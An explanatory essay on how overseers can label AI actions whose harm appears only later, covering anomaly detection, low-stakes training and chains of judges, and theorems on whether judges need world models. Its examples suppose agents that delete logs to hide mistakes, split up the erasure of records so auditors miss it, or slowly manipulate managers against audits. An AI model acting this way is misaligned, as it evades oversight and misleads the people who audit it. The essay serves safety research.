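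Even an honest agent and a perceptive judge can choose the wrong label this way, because delayed harm often comes from familiar outputs. Any engineer understands a command that deletes logs, and any chemistry student understands the answer about powders. A list of permitted outputs has the same problem, because somebody would put log deletion on it.

### Why the system chose the output

AI systems can produce identical outputs for different reasons. One agent might delete a log to free up a full disk, and another to hide a mistake recorded in it. The Alignment Research Center hopes to use this difference to improve an imperfect detector.

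The group plans to use mechanistic anomaly detection to tell benign actions from those selected to look benign. This method examines a network's internal workings for signs that something happened for an unusual reason. A developer would start with many actions known to be fine and work out what inside the system explains why they look fine. If a new action looks just as good but needs a different explanation, the judge flags it. Flagging an action doesn't require knowing what the harm would be or when it would come. The method could distinguish the two versions of the program with the 256-bit value, which no one can do by reading the code.

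Nobody can yet reliably label outputs without forecasting their outcomes, and the problem has much the same difficulties as eliciting latent knowledge. Even partial success may be useful. A system that tries to cause harm will probably slip up occasionally, and the Alignment Research Center wants to estimate the chance of such slips even when they are too rare to observe. A thief who tampers with cameras might get caught only once in a trillion attempts, but a developer who could estimate that chance could train the system to reduce it.

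However, the approach can't catch honest mistakes. The Alignment Research Center argues that catastrophic actions are too complex for AI systems to stumble into at random. This is plausible for building a doomsday device, but much less plausible for leaving out a check on a blank setting, which takes no planning. In the example of the 10,000 log deletions, the agents deleted the three logs that an auditor will need for the same reason as the other 9,997, so examining the agents' motives couldn't distinguish those three deletions from the rest.

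The rule also fails for hazardous knowledge, but in a different way. An assistant may answer questions about microbes and air flow simply to be helpful, while only the person asking intends harm.

### Judging only the next day

A judge could also forecast only over a period short enough to get right. That would be safe in what Christiano calls a low-stakes setting, where any small number of decisions matters little. If an AI system starts to behave badly there, its developers collect new data and retrain it, and they lose little in the meantime.

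In the formal version, ρ is the most that any one decision can cost, k is how many decisions pass before developers can train on the latest data, and T is the total number of decisions. The goal is to do nearly as well as a system that always does what people want, with a total loss of no more than roughly

ρ × k × √T

If ρ is $100 and k is 10, mistakes cost an average of about $10 per decision after 10,000 decisions and $1 after a million. The system keeps making mistakes, but their average cost per decision falls as it makes more decisions.

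Delayed harm makes k very large. Suppose agents delete 1,000 logs a day and the harm from a deletion takes two years to appear. Developers then can't train on the outcome until 730,000 decisions later, so k is 730,000. The limit above is lower than the worst possible loss, ρ × T, only when T is greater than k², which takes about 1.5 million years at this rate. A sharper formula might shorten this a great deal, but the agents would still learn nothing from outcomes for the first two years.

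Christiano recognizes that the best decision may depend on facts nobody learns until years later. In that case, he would settle for a system that does as well as possible by the best estimates available at the time, so the training signal would come from a forecast.

Christiano also points out that low stakes don't guarantee safety. Even if safeguards force every big change to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days, things can still go badly wrong if people don't understand the pieces, without any single decision being a disaster. For example, a thousand agents might each delete a different day of payment records. No auditor would notice one missing day, but together the agents would have erased almost three years of records.

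In their 2021 report, Christiano, Cotra and Xu suggested using a chain of judges to evaluate futures that today's judge couldn't understand. They assumed that an AI system can honestly answer simple questions about what would happen after an action. Today's judge uses those answers to evaluate only the next 24 hours and to choose who should judge after that. The default choice is the same judge a day later, but it could be somebody wiser. That person evaluates the following day and chooses the next judge, and so on. Later judges have had time to learn, so they can eventually evaluate things the first judge couldn't have understood.

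All of this happens in the AI system's predictions, before anyone acts. To label a log deletion with a two-year horizon, the system would have to predict about 730 handovers, through to the last one. Under the proposal, today's judge therefore doesn't have to understand the distant future, but the AI system still has to predict it. If the judge actually acted today and left the rest to tomorrow, the logs would already be gone, and the successor could only record the loss.

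Gradual manipulation is a further problem. If an assistant slowly turned a company's managers against audits, each manager would change so little from one day to the next that they would still trust their next-day self as the judge. After a year, the judge could be someone the manager would never have chosen at the start.

### The forecast inside each rule

Each of these rules still depends on a prediction that somebody made earlier about which features of an output tend to come before harm. A judge who relies on reversibility expects harm to come from changes that nobody can undo. A judge who refuses unclear outputs expects them to be more dangerous than familiar ones, and a judge who looks at motives expects harm to come mostly from bad intentions. These general expectations are reasonable, and they save the judge from making a new forecast for every output, but they are right only as long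 as those features still tend to come before harm.

Suppose a bank lets its agents delete any log older than 90 days. Whoever wrote the rule knew that auditors rarely ask for older logs, and at first only 3 in 10,000 deletions cause trouble. Then a regulator starts to examine two years of payments, and the rate rises to 2,000 in 10,000. The commands and the age of the logs look the same as before, so a judge who follows the rule will keep labeling every deletion harmless until somebody revises it, and revising it before the losses occur requires forecasting them.

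A labeling rule learned from past outcomes still depends on a forecast. Nobody has to make an explicit prediction to train a detector on 10,000 old deletions, but using it on new ones assumes that auditors will keep behaving as they did. Even with a formal proof that a program can delete files only inside one folder, someone still has to predict whether anyone will need that folder's contents.

This argument shows that someone has to predict something, but not that the judge must have a detailed world model. Several recent theorems are relevant to that stronger claim.

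### What the theorems require of a judge

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) studies a decision-maker who sees some facts and makes one choice, which a known rule scores. The world can change in many ways, and the decision-maker learns what has changed but gets no chance to practice. The paper proves that if the decision-maker chooses optimally after every change in a large class, those choices alone are enough to reconstruct a causal model of everything that affects the score, except in some worlds with very finely tuned probabilities. If the choices are only nearly optimal, the reconstructed model is approximate and may omit weak causes. Conversely, a good enough causal model is sufficient for choosing well.

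The proof works by finding the point where the label changes. Suppose that, in the log deletion example, the threshold is 1 percentage point and a loss can happen only if an audit is due. Somebody tells the judge that audits are due on 1% of the servers, then 2%, and so on, and the label changes from harmless to harmful at 5%. The judge must then be treating the chance of a loss, given an audit, as 20%, because 5% of 20% is 1%. If the labels are right for every share of audited servers, 20% is also the true figure. A judge with a fixed rule never changes the label, so that judge must be wrong either above 5% or below it.

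This result applies fairly directly to judges, since Richens and Everitt explicitly include classification. Their proof assumes that the decision can't affect the events that determine its score. This holds for someone labeling stored examples but not for a guardrail whose "harmful" label stops the action, though they expect the result to extend to such cases. A more important limit is that the theorem applies only to judges who decide well after a very wide range of changes to every relevant part of the world. A judge who works for one bank, where little changes, may do well with much less causal knowledge.

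Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider agents that pursue goals with many steps. Each goal is a sequence of subgoals, and the agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent on every goal of up to n steps. The world has a finite number of states, the agent sees all of them, and it can always get from any one to any other. If P is the true probability that an action in one state leads to another, then the agent's choices reveal an estimate of P whose error is at most

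√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

The researchers get this estimate by giving the agent either-or goals. For example, it must commit at the start to seeing a server restart fail either at most k times in 100 attempts or more than k times. The value of k at which the agent switches from one goal to the other shows roughly how often restarts fail.

The formula allows an agent to know little about rare events. For an agent that succeeds at least half as often as the best possible one on goals of 201 steps, the error is at most about four percentage points when a transition's probability P is 10%. When P is one in 100,000, the error can be as large as 45 in 100,000, or 45 times P. Guaranteeing an error smaller than P would take goals of about 400,000 steps. Richens and colleagues note that agents need not learn such unlikely transitions, but these are often the ones that matter for judging delayed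 harm.

They also prove that the result does not hold for agents that care only about the immediate effect of their next action. Nobody can infer anything about the world's probabilities from such an agent's choices, even optimal ones. That may explain why a MONA agent needs little foresight of its own, since the overseer supplies it. A judge falls between these two kinds of agent, because it gives a single answer instead of pursuing a long-term goal, but the answer is about events that may be years away.

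*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and see only part of the world. The extension requires goals that refer to the true state of the world. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, the agent can be optimal without modeling the rest. Similarly, a judge scored on predicting records of thefts, rather than the thefts themselves, doesn't need to model thefts that leave no record.

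### How much of a model is enough

The closest match to labeling is in Nayebi's *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026). An agent bets on whether an event will follow a given series of actions, and Nayebi measures how far its bets fall short of the best possible ones on average. An agent with a small average shortfall must usually pick the right side when the odds are far from even. It also can't treat two situations as the same if they call for opposite bets with high confidence.

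But this test forces the agent to learn something only if it includes enough cases where "harmful" is clearly the better bet, as well as enough where "harmless" is. If three log deletions in 10,000 are harmful and nothing distinguishes them in advance, "harmless" is the better bet every time. An agent that always answers "harmless" then gets a perfect score without modeling anything, which is the same problem that made accuracy a poor measure of forecasts.

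The remedy is to have the agent choose between winning if the harm occurs and winning a lottery with a known chance, say 1%. With K lotteries whose chances are evenly spaced between 0 and 100%, an agent that always chooses correctly reveals the probability of the harm with a typical error of at most 1/(2K). Guaranteeing an error of at most one in 100,000 this way would take 50,000 lotteries.

A label needs only one threshold. If the threshold for a deletion is 1%, the judge has to know whether the risk is above or below 1%, not whether it is 2% or 40%. This is the best reply to the claim that judges need a full world model. Nayebi emphasizes that what an agent must represent depends on what its tasks test, so a judge with one threshold and one kind of output can work with a coarse model. The judge also doesn't need to know everything about cause and effect. The harm formula compares what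 happens with and without an output, so a judge can apply it without being able to count how many patients each treatment harmed. Counting them would require knowing what would have happened to the same patient under a different treatment, and Nayebi shows that even perfect knowledge of each action's effects doesn't settle that.

The model also need not cover the whole situation. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici et al., 2026) studies models that make predictions only for actions likely to achieve what the agent intends. In tests where a robot arm moved blocks on a table, a language model used this way had fewer possibilities to search and earned higher rewards than one that tried to predict everything. A judge of the folder-emptying program could likewise ignore most of the hospital and model only which files the program can reach.

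Someone still has to decide which part of the world the model can leave out. In one of the block-stacking tests, Khetarpal and colleagues gave the robot a perfect simulator but introduced errors into its list of actions worth considering. When its search was limited, the robot failed badly because it never simulated the actions it needed. A judge whose local model covers the disk but not the auditors can make the same kind of mistake. The model would predict exactly how much space a deletion frees, but it would give the judge no reason to ask the bank about the spring audit.
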